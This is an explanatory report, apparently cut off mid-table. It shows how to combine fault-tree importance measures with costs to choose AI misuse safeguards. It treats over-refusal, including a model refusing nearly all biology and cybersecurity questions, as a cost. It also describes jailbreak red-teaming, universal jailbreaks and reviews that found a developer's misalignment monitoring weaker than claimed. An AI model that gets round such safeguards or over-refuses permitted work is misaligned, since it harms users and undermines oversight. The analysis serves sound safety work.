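# Combining importance measures with cost to choose portfolios of AI safeguards

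## What importance measures show and what a spending decision also needs

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding how a particular harm could happen and how probable it is. The analyst starts from the harm, traces it back to the failures that could produce it, and records which combinations of failures are enough to cause it. An importance measure is a number, calculated from the tree, that rates how much one failure matters to the harm. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have used both for decades. AI developers and regulators face similar choices about safeguards. A company that releases a powerful model can spend money on stricter filters, identity checks, human reviewers and much else, but it can't afford all of them at full strength. Importance measures help with that decision but don't settle it, because they rate failures rather than the safeguards the company has to choose among.

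Fault trees came out of US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early Apollo calculation put the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back unacceptably low, which discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the 1986 Challenger accident. The first large-scale application was in nuclear power, in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

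AI researchers have begun to borrow the method. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, include fault trees in their review of classical techniques that could carry over to advanced AI. They complain that most published estimates measure only what a model can do, which is just one input to a risk estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) goes further and uses tests of safeguards to produce a quantitative estimate of misuse risk, which can be compared with a threshold.

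### The tree for an invented example

All figures in the following example are invented. A developer offers a model that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a dangerous pathogen. The developer expects 10 serious misuse attempts a year and measures its costs in millions of dollars a year.

Ordinary users must pass an account check, which is an access control (a rule or check that decides who may use a model or a capability). Their requests then go through a filter, an automated classifier that blocks or reroutes dangerous requests or answers. Vetted users have passed a stricter review and face neither barrier, so a misuser who obtains a vetted account gets help directly. Even with help, the misuser must still pass an external bottleneck, a barrier outside the AI system such as DNA order screening.

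| Letter | Failure | Probability per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | The external bottleneck doesn't stop the misuser | 0.2 |
| A | The account check doesn't keep the misuser out | 0.5 |
| F | The filter doesn't block the help | 0.1 |
| V | The misuser has a compromised vetted account | 0.01 |

Real plans have roughly these layers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists measures that train a model to refuse harmful requests or that suppress its ability to answer them. It also lists "societal readiness" measures, which harden defences outside the model so that severe harm stays difficult even with AI assistance.

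The harm at the top of a fault tree is the top event. Below it sit gates. An AND gate lets failure through only when everything feeding into it has failed, while an OR gate needs just one of its inputs. In the example:

harm = B AND ((A AND F) OR V)

A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two: {B, A, F}, the route through an ordinary account, and {B, V}, the route through a vetted one. Each set contains at least two failures, so no single failure causes the harm, but B is in both sets.

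The misuser gets help through the ordinary route with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and through the vetted route with probability 0.01. Both routes fail with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the misuser gets help from at least one with probability 0.0595. Multiplying by 0.2 for the external bottleneck gives a top event probability of 0.0119 per attempt. At 10 attempts a year, the expected number of harms is 0.119 a year, or about one every eight years.

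Fault tree software often approximates the overall probability by adding the probabilities of the cut sets, which here gives (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.012. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts attempts in which both routes would have worked. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell users to switch to a more exact method when the sum exceeds 0.1, and this example is well below that.

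This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that the two barriers fail independently. If whatever gets a misuser past the account check also tends to get them past the filter, 0.05 is too low. In the extreme case that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe, when one barrier fails the other always fails too, so the second barrier adds no protection.

The other assumption is that the analyst has found all the routes. Jackson and colleagues think classical methods fit AI badly here because they need failure modes that someone can specify in advance, whereas large language models work in open-ended settings, have opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that mask the error. A missing route also distorts the importance of the failures already in the tree. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made this point about nuclear plants in *Importance Measures Derived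 from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the nuclear regulator. Suppose the developer in the example has overlooked another way around both the account check and the filter, one that works in 4% of attempts. A perfect filter would then remove about 49% of the true risk, not the 83% calculated from the tree.

### Four measures of importance

All four measures come from recalculating the top event's probability, Q (0.0119), under a changed assumption about one failure. Q0 is the probability if that failure never occurs, and Q1 is the probability if it always occurs.

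- **Birnbaum importance** = Q1 − Q0. This is the rate at which the top event's probability changes as the failure's probability changes.
- **Risk achievement worth** = Q1 / Q. This is the factor by which risk would grow if the failure were certain.
- **Risk reduction worth** = Q / Q0. This is the factor by which risk would shrink if the failure never occurred.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance** = 1 − 1 / (risk reduction worth), or equally (Q − Q0) / Q. This is the share of the risk that would vanish if the failure never occurred.

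If V, the compromised vetted account, never happened, only the ordinary route would remain, and the top event's probability would be 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If V always happened, every misuser would get help and only the external bottleneck could prevent the top event, so the probability would be 0.2. Birnbaum importance is therefore 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. Risk achievement worth is 0.2 / 0.0119 = 16.8, risk reduction worth is 0.0119 / 0.01 = 1.19, and Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 − 1/1.19 = 0.16. The same steps give the rest of the table.

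| Failure | Q0 | Q1 | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B (external bottleneck) | 0 | 0.0595 | 0.0595 | 1.00 | infinite | 5 |
| F (filter) | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.83 | 5.95 | 8.5 |
| A (account check) | 0.002 | 0.0218 | 0.0198 | 0.83 | 5.95 | 1.8 |
| V (vetted account) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 16.8 |

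Rausand's lecture slides *Component Importance* show that Birnbaum importance also equals the probability that a failure is critical, meaning that, given the state of everything else, that failure decides the outcome. This makes it easy to check by hand. The filter decides the outcome when the external bottleneck fails, the account check fails and the misuser has no vetted account, so its Birnbaum importance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.099.

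Definitions of these measures vary, so they should be checched before comparing these numbers with figures from elsewhere. The two "worth" measures come from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines each as either a ratio or a difference. As a difference, the risk reduction worth of V is 0.0119 − 0.01 = 0.0019. The difference can also be calculated for B, where the ratio divides by zero. Rausand marks such ratios as not applicable, while a looser convention calls them infinite. Some writers subtract one from the ratios, which would turn 16.8 into 15.8.

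Definitions differ most for Fussell-Vesely importance. Stamatelatos and colleagues calculate it by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain the failure. For V that gives 0.002 / 0.0119 = 0.168, compared with 0.160 in the table. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, call the table's version "fractional contribution" and note that it is also called Fussell-Vesely importance. They recommend it for setting priorities because the cut-set version also counts cases in which the harm would have happened anyway. In the example, these are the attempts in which both routes work, and they make little difference. The gap between the two versions can grow with larger failure probabilities.

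### Why the rankings disagree

The vetted account ranks first by Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth but last by Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth, even though none of these numbers is wrong.

In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä write the top event's probability as a linear function of one failure's probability X, with every other failure probability held fixed: risk = aX + b. For the vetted account the line is 0.19V + 0.01, and for the filter it is 0.099F + 0.002. Birnbaum importance is the slope a. Risk achievement worth compares today's risk with the risk at X = 1, while risk reduction worth and Fussell-Vesely importance compare it with the risk at X = 0. The vetted account has the steepest line of the four, but its X is already only 0.01, so the risk could rise a lot if X increased but fall only slightly if X dropped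 to 0.

Each measure suits a different question. Birnbaum importance shows how sensitive the top event's probability is to a small change or error in an input. If the true value of V is 0.02 rather than 0.01, the top event's probability rises by 0.0019, while an error of the same size in A adds only about 0.0002. Rausand suggests using the measure to decide which estimates are worth improving with better data.

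Risk achievement worth measures how much risk rises if a barrier disappears. With the filter down, the probability of harm per attempt rises from 0.0119 to 0.101. Vesely and colleagues meant the measure for maintenance and reliability assurance. The analogous use here would be deciding which safeguards need monitoring, backups and a quick response when they break. The high value for V is a good reason to guard vetted accounts carefully, but it doesn't show that guarding them better than now would help much.

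Of the importance measures, risk reduction worth and Fussell-Vesely importance come closest to what a buyer wants to know, but they show only the most that an improvement could achieve. They always give the same ranking, since each is a function of the other.

The account check and the filter both score 0.83, because a perfect version of either would close the ordinary route completely, but their slopes differ by a factor of five. Cutting the filter's failure probability by five percentage points, from 0.10 to 0.05, lowers the top event's probability by 0.00495. Cutting the account check's by five points, from 0.50 to 0.45, lowers it by only 0.00099. Halving either failure probability, however, lowers it by 0.00495. Which barrier looks more worth improving therefore depends on whether a given amount of engineering effort reduces failure probability by a fixed number of percentage points or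 by a fixed proportion, and fault trees don't contain that information.

Combining measures doesn't solve this problem. Laitonen and Niemelä show that if the failure's probability X is known, risk achievement worth can be calculated from Fussell-Vesely importance as 1 + FV × (1/X − 1), so reporting both adds less than it seems to. They prefer to report Birnbaum importance with the failure probability. These two numbers are independent, and their product is the most risk that fixing the failure could remove. The product is 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019 for V and 0.099 × 0.1 = 0.0099 for F.

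Cut-off scores don't help here either. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards quotes one nuclear scheme that rates a component "high" if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1, and all four failures in the example exceed that threshold. Schemes like this exist to sort the very many components of a nuclear plant, and sorting is what importance measures do best. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the failures accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability, and that allocation methods based on importance have cut resource use by as much as 40% with no increase in that probability. Sorting is very useful when hundreds of items cost money and most of them barely matter, but the developer in the example has only four failures to consider, and all of them matter.

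### What the buyer still lacks

A safeguard option is a specific change the developer can buy, such as a stricter filter, with an estimated effect and a cost. To choose among options, the developer needs to know how much improvement each can achieve, what each costs, and how purchases affect one another, none of which is in the importance table.

**Achievable improvement.** Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth assume a perfect fix, and nobody sells a perfect filter. Rausand defines a "credible improvement potential", which replaces perfection with the best level that is realistic, for instance the state of the art. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Recent advances in system reliability optimization driven by importance measures*, trace essentially the same idea to work from 1989. For a change to one failure the calculation is short:

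reduction in risk = Birnbaum importance × (old failure probability − new failure probability)

Because the relationship is linear, this calculation is exact for a change of any size, as long as nothing else in the tree changes. It can change which improvement ranks first. Compromised vetted accounts have the highest Birnbaum importance, but eliminating them altogether would lower the top event's probability by 0.0019, slightly less than the 0.00198 from improving the filter from a 10% failure rate to 8%.

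By contrast, the external bottleneck, DNA order screening, has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1.00, the maximum, because no harm occurs unless it fails. But an AI developer doesn't run the companies that do the screening. It may be able to pay or lobby for better screening, or it may have little or no influence. A government using the same fault tree and table would have different options.

None of the four formulas includes cost. Halving the filter's failure probability and halving the account check's would each reduce the top event's probability to 0.00695, so on risk alone the developer has no reason to prefer either. If one costs ten times as much as the other, the cheaper one is the obvious choice. The developer also has to account for lost usefulness, such as the legitimate requests that a stricter filter would block.

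Some reliability engineers have built cost into the importance measures themselves. Si and colleagues list one variant that scales Birnbaum importance by the cost of adding a backup component. An analyst who uses it is already comparing purchases, and still has to get the cost figures from outside the tree. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) write in *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* that experts often choose actions from the importance measures and consider cost and feasibility only afterwards, which can lead to a worse choice than necessary.

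**Effects of purchases on one another.** Importance measures are calculated by changing one failure at a time, so they don't show how one purchase affects the value of another. The four Fussell-Vesely values in the table add up to 2.82, although the whole risk is only 1, because removing any one of several failures can prevent the same harm. A perfect account check would remove 83% of the risk. Adding a perfect filter would then remove no more, because the account check would already have closed the ordinary route.

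The same thing happens, in a milder form, with realistic improvements. Halving F alone saves 0.00495, and so does halving A alone. Halving both saves 0.007425 and leaves the top event's probability at 0.004475. Adding the two separate savings gives 0.0099, which overstates the benefit by a third and implies a final probability of 0.002. Once the filter fails half as often, the account check has fewer filter failures to protect against, so the check's Birnbaum importance drops from 0.0198 to 0.0099.

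A purchase also changes the importance scores of failures it doesn't affect. After the developer halves F, the Fussell-Vesely importance of the vetted account rises from 0.16 to 0.28. Vetted accounts are as safe as before, but they now contribute a larger share of a smaller total risk. Laitonen and Niemelä describe a larger shift in a water line with one pump and one valve. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel cuts the system's failure probability from about 0.01 to 0.00002 and raises the Fussell-Vesely importance of the unchanged pipe from 0.001 to 0.47. Someone who saw the scores without the total failure probability could easily think the pipe had become more dangerous.

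Safeguards can also cost less and reduce risk more in combination than their separate figures suggest. In an example from Mancuso and colleagues, based on the airlock of a nuclear plant, a calibration test costs 30 units and makes a valve failure 10 times less likely, and a sensor costs 40 and makes it 100 times less likely. Together they cost 60 units, not 70, and make the failure 10,000 times less likely, not the 1,000 times that multiplying their separate effects would give, so the buyer has to evaluate the pair as a separate option.

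The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought decisions are best based on each option's effect on the overall risk, and that importance measures are for situations where this effect is hard to calculate. With four failures and two cut sets, this effect is easy to calculate if the developer can say how each option would change A, F, B and V.

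## Listing safeguard options and estimating what each would achieve

To turn a failure in the tree into a safeguard option, the developer has to name a specific change that would make the failure less likely and estimate the failure's probability before and after that change. No one can estimate the effect of an option as vague as "a better filter."

Safeguards rarely match failures one to one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a hypothetical developer with six safeguards: training the model to refuse, identity checks, classifiers on requests and answers, account bans backed by reports to the police, bounties for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse), and daily retraining on the jailbreaks found. In the running example, refusal training, classifiers, bounties and retraining would all mainly lower F. Identity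 checks would lower A. They would also lower F a little, because a banned user who can't easily open a new account gets fewer tries at the filter.

Other safeguards don't change any of the probabilities in the tree. Reports to the police might deter some people, which would reduce the number of attempts below 10 a year. Measures that limit the damage from a successful attempt would make the top event less harmful without making it less likely.

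The developer in the example has settled on four options, each of which changes one failure. The effects and costs, like all the example's figures, are illustrative. Costs are in millions of dollars a year and include lost usefulness.

| Option | Change | Cost | Birnbaum importance | Reduction in risk per attempt | Risk per attempt if bought alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f: stricter filter | F from 0.1 to 0.02 | 4 | 0.099 | 0.00792 | 0.00398 |
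| b: stronger external bottleneck | B from 0.2 to 0.1 | 6 | 0.0595 | 0.00595 | 0.00595 |
| a: identity verification | A from 0.5 to 0.25 | 3 | 0.0198 | 0.00495 | 0.00695 |
| v: hardened vetted accounts | V from 0.01 to 0.002 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.00152 | 0.01038 |

### Importance times change

Each reduction in the table is the failure's Birnbaum importance multiplied by the change in its probability. The rule follows from the definitions of Q0 and Q1. A failure with probability X either happens in a given attempt, which gives the top event probability Q1, or doesn't, which gives it probability Q0. Averaging over the two cases gives

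Q = X × Q1 + (1 − X) × Q0 = Q0 + X × (Q1 − Q0)

If the failures are independent, neither Q0 nor Q1 depends on X. So when an option moves X to a new value X′ and leaves everything else alone, Q0 cancels out:

Q − Q′ = (Q1 − Q0) × (X − X′)

For the stricter filter, this is 0.099 × 0.08 = 0.00792, about two-thirds of the original risk. At 10 attempts a year, the expected number of harms falls to 0.0398 a year, or about one every 25 years.

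The four reductions add up to 0.02034, which is more than the entire risk of 0.0119, so subtracting their sum would give a negative probability of harm. Recalculating the tree with all four options in place gives a probability of 0.000699.

The options' separate savings can't be added together, because each purchase changes the importance of the other failures. The account check's Birnbaum importance is B × F × (1 − V), so it drops from 0.0198 to 0.00396 when the stricter filter cuts F to 0.02. Identity verification saves 0.00495 when bought alone, but only 0.25 × 0.00396 = 0.00099 when added to the stricter filter. Together the two options save 0.00891, whereas their separate savings add up to 0.01287.

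Options on different routes, by contrast, save more together than the sum of their separate savings, though only slightly more here. The stricter filter and the hardened vetted accounts save 0.009504 together, compared with a sum of 0.00944, because in a few attempts both routes work and closing only one doesn't stop the attempt.

An analyst can still use the rule for several purchases by taking them one at a time and updating the importance after each.

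### Estimates from experts

These calculations require probabilities that real developers don't have. Nobody has a record of hundreds of serious misuse attempts from which to count how often a filter failed.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a way to fill such gaps with structured expert judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

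1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists give 560 combinations, which the analysts cut down using historical data, plausibility and the ways in which AI is likely to help.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage if they do. For the probability, the analysts work backwards from the harm, much as in fault tree analysis.
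3. **Estimate the risk without AI**, using past incidents and expert review.
4. **Choose indicators of what an AI model can do.** In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. **Ask experts how AI would change each factor.** A typical question is how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a step with a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them.
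6. **Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation**, which draws many random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk for each draw.

The procedure measures how much risk an AI model adds, but a buyer of safeguards needs to know how much each option would reduce risk. The buyer could estimate this by adapting the fifth step to ask experts for the same probability twice, once with the safeguard option and once without it.

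Murray and colleagues ran one small check on how far the answers can be trusted. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and sent all twelve to an expert reviewer, who objected to each of the false ones. So at least one expert can spot planted errors, although this doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of the uncertainty. It presents nine models of different cyberattacks. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. AI helped attackers make more and better attempts, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

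Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of the nine models. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The team also had language models act as experts to produce estimates in bulk. The simulated estimates were close to the human ones for probabilities but often much lower for quantities, and they had narrower ranges. A developer who relied on them alone could estimate a lower risk and be more confident in that estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

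This pattern makes safeguards somewhat easier to compare. The four options' reductions per attempt depend only on the probabilities A, F, B and V. Experts would probably disagree about the number of attempts a year, but that number affects whether an option is worth its cost, not which option reduces risk most.

Experts can appear to agree on small probabilities when they don't. If one expert puts V at 0.01 and another puts it at 0.03, their estimates are only two percentage points apart. But if the higher figure is right and hardening the vetted accounts still cuts V by 80%, the option reduces the risk per attempt by 0.00456 instead of 0.00152, making it nearly as effective as identity verification.

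The assumption that steps are independent is another weak point. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues try to avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, and steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier one. This limits double counting but can't guarantee that the remaining steps are independent. They also point out a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. High confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. For example, if ten claims are independent and we are 99% confident in each, we can be only about 90% confident that all ten are true.

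### From red-team effort to risk

Experts can judge a filter better if a red team has attacked it. A red team is a group of people the developer pays to get round its safeguards. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks over red-teaming because red-team results apply to one model and soon go out of date. That choice makes sense for tracking what models can do, but a benchmark of a model's abilities doesn't measure how well a filter blocks them, so a developer who wants to estimate F needs red-team results or something like them.

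*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how to get from such results to a risk estimate. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm. Red-team members try to get useful answers, and the developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests they fulfil. Answers score from 0 (no help) to 1 (help as good as the unprotected model would give).

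The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the main test. Red-team members whose behaviour would have led to a ban keep their accounts and receive a time penalty instead. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

The result is a cost in time. To convert it into risk, the developer first needs a curve showing how a misuser's chance of success grows with time spent when the model has no safeguards. Safeguards stretch this curve out. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 10 weeks of work with the unprotected model gives a 20% chance of success, and that getting the same answers out of the protected model takes 6 extra weeks. The misuser then needs 16 weeks to reach 20%. In symbols,

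p_protected(t + e) = p_unprotected(t)

where t is the time the work would take without safeguards and e is the extra time spent evading them. The developer then combines the new curve with an estimate of how long misusers are willing to keep trying:

annual risk = N × D × ∫ p_protected(t) × w(t) dt

Here N is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and w(t) is the distribution of the time misusers will spend. Subtracting the risk in a world without the AI model gives the risk that the AI model adds. To value a stricter filter, the developer could red-team both it and the current filter, calculate the risk from each set of results, and compare the two.

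F is the probability that a misuser gets the help at some point before giving up, so it depends on the misuser's persistence as well as on the filter. It can be far higher than the share of harmful requests that get through the filter. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success would be 0.096 after 10 tries, close to the example's F of 0.1, and 0.63 after 100 tries. A developer who used the 1% as F in the tree would badly underestimate the risk.

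The safety case's model rests on six assumptions, some of which the paper acknowledges are false. One is that attempts are independent, but a single person can find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, and post it online. F then rises for every attempt at once. To account for this, the paper simulates a sudden, complete collapse of the safeguards. Risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold in the simulation because misuse attempts take time. The developer has promised to respond within one month. However, the three-month figure depends on the example's settings, and the paper describes the model as a toy model. It leaves open how to handle harms that need only a few requests or that happen within days.

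The paper mainly handles false assumptions by making them conservative, so that they err towards overstating risk. This works for showing that risk is below a threshold, but less well for choosing between options, because what an option achieves is the difference between two estimates. Suppose the developer cautiously puts the current filter's F at 0.1 when the truth is 0.05, and the stricter filter really would bring it to 0.02. The stricter filter would then reduce risk by 0.00297 per attempt, not 0.00792, and would rank below the stronger external bottleneck, which would reduce it by 0.00348. To choose between options, the developer needs best guesses with honest ranges, even if it uses cautious figures to decide whether to release the model.

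Red-team estimates also assume that the filter is switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI developer ran without these filters on contractors' exchanges for 11 months. Because the users were contractors, the case is weak evidence of how often a malicious outsider could have got help, but it shows that a filter's failure probability has to include the chance that it isn't running. If the stricter filter failed in 2% of attempts when on, but was off for 5% of all attempts, F would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, more than three times the red team's figure of 0.02.

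### Low risk without effective safeguards

Real-world results could replace some of these estimates, but for rare harms they arrive too slowly. The developer in the example has a 30% chance of seeing no harm in ten years with no new safeguards, and a 67% chance with the stricter filter. Ten years without harm would therefore be only weak evidence that the filter had worked.

Risk can also be low for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other dangers, the danger that the company's models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. It claims separately that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms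 of misalignment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

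The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. In May, METR (2026) had taken a similar view of an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. METR judged the risk very low because the model lacked the necessary ability, but said the report's own evidence wasn't enough to establish that.

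Both reviews concern what a model might do by itself, but the same confusion can arise with misuse. The running example assumes that the model's help is always good enough to be dangerous. If it were good enough in only one attempt in ten, this condition would enter the tree through an AND gate and reduce the risk to a tenth, or 0.00119 per attempt, before the developer had bought anything. A competitor with a fully capable model could buy the stricter filter, identity verification and the stronger external bottleneck and still have a higher risk, 0.0015.

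Suppose the first developer releases a fully capable model with the same safeguards as before. Its risk rises tenfold to 0.0119, while the competitor's stays at 0.0015. The reduction in risk from the stricter filter also rises tenfold, from 0.000792 to 0.00792 per attempt. A developer deciding whether to buy that filter should therefore estimate the filter's effect on both its current model and the models it expects to release while the filter is in use.

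## Pricing each safeguard, including lost usefulness

In the running example, the stricter filter (option f) removes about two-thirds of the risk. The developer's accounts would list its cost as $1 million a year, all for computing. The option table lists $4 million because it also includes the loss to users whose harmless requests are blocked, which the developer's accounts omit.

### The cost account

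An option costs whatever people give up because the developer bought it, no matter who ends up paying. For an AI safeguard, the account has roughly these lines:

| Item | What to count |
| --- | --- |
| Development | Building, training and testing the safeguard |
| Computing | Running it on every request |
| Staff | Reviewers, red teams, engineers who keep it up to date, and support for users it blocks by mistake |
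| Delay | Slower answers, or a later release of the model |
| Privacy and identity checks | Data that users must let the developer keep, time they spend proving who they are, and the loss to people who give up |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the safeguard blocks or sends to a weaker model |

An option's cost includes only what changes when the developer adopts it. If the developer already employs reviewers and f gives them no extra work, their salaries are not included. One-off spending is spread over the years the safeguard lasts, so a classifier that costs $2 million to build and lasts two years adds $1 million a year.

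Over-refusal is the hardest item to price, and it can easily be the largest. The calculation itself is simple:

over-refusal cost = legitimate requests × added false-block rate × loss per block

The developer in the example handles a billion legitimate requests a year. The stricter filter wrongly blocks an extra 0.3% of them, or 3 million requests. Each false block costs the user $1 on average, for a total loss of $3 million a year. Computing adds $1 million, and the example treats every other item as negligible for f. All figures are illustrative.

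A developer that left out the $3 million would price f at 1. The portfolio f, a, v (the stricter filter, identity verification and hardened vetted accounts) would then seem to cost 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, when it costs 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The mistake also makes safeguards that work by inconveniencing users look too cheap compared with those the developer pays for in cash.

Waiting time usually accounts for little of the usefulness lost to a safeguard. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compare small "guard" models, which screen requests and answers, on a current Nvidia processor and on their own chip, which exists only as a design. Their figures imply that a guard model takes up to about 40 milliseconds to reach a verdict on the Nvidia processor. If every request had to wait that long, the delay would total about 11,000 hours over a billion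 requests. A person reading a reply wouldn't notice 40 milliseconds, but an AI agent that made 500 calls one after another would take 20 seconds longer.

### What a false block costs

The $1 in the example is an average over very different losses. A student who has to rephrase a question loses a few seconds, while a company whose coding agent stops overnight may lose a day's work.

How much usefulness a safeguard removes depends largely on what the user gets instead of the blocked answer. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports how Fable scored when the testing company Vals AI gave it graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged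 questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. On exam questions like these, the user loses little from a switch to the weaker model (a "fallback") and a lot from a refusal.

Fallbacks hurt performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. Those tasks may have been harder, so the fallbacks may not explain the whole gap.

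Averages can hide where the losses fall. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when it counted refusals as failures, yet Fable refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. In the invented example, 3 million false blocks at an average of $1 could be 2.97 million that cost nothing and 30,000 that cost $100 each. The developer could then recover nearly all of the $3 million by finding another way to serve a small group of people. It therefore makes sense to do the multiplication separately for each group of users and add up the results.

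To estimate the loss per block, a developer can measure how long blocked users take to get their answer some other way, and whether they cancel more often than similar users who had no blocks. The damage may extend well beyond the blocked request. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. This is one founder's impression, but it concerns customers' overall use of Claude, which a count of blocked requests would miss.

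The estimate is worth some effort because f's price depends heavily on it. At 10 cents per block, f would cost $1.3 million a year instead of $4 million. At $5 per block, it would cost $16 million.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of how its filters affect computing and refusals. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained on artificial examples to recognise dangerous requests and answers. Other models generate these examples from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic refused. That makes f's invented 0.3 points plausible. At the example's volume and price per block, the added refusals alone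 would cost $3.8 million a year.

The benefit is harder to state, because the best-known safety result comes from a different version than the 23.7% and 0.38-point figures. Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. For the later version with lower overhead, which produced the two figures, they used automated tests instead. With that version, the model refused more than 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a later bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. A buyer therefore can't assume that the prototype's safety result applies to the version with lower overhead.

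The follow-up paper is more useful to a buyer because it measures computing, refusals and weaknesses for each of several systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs:

- **Last generation:** one classifier checks requests, and a separate one checks answers.
- **Exchange classifier:** a single classifier checks each answer together with the request that led to it.
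- **Two-stage cascade:** a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger one.
- **Production system:** the cheap first stage is a probe, a tiny classifier that works from calculations the guarded model has already made. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier.

A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table's last column, which isn't from the paper, uses the example's figures of a billion requests and $1 per block, and assumes that computing for the last-generation system costs $1 million a year.

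| System | Computing (last generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Number found | Illustrative cost, $ million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 | 1.73 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 | 1.88 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 | 0.64 |
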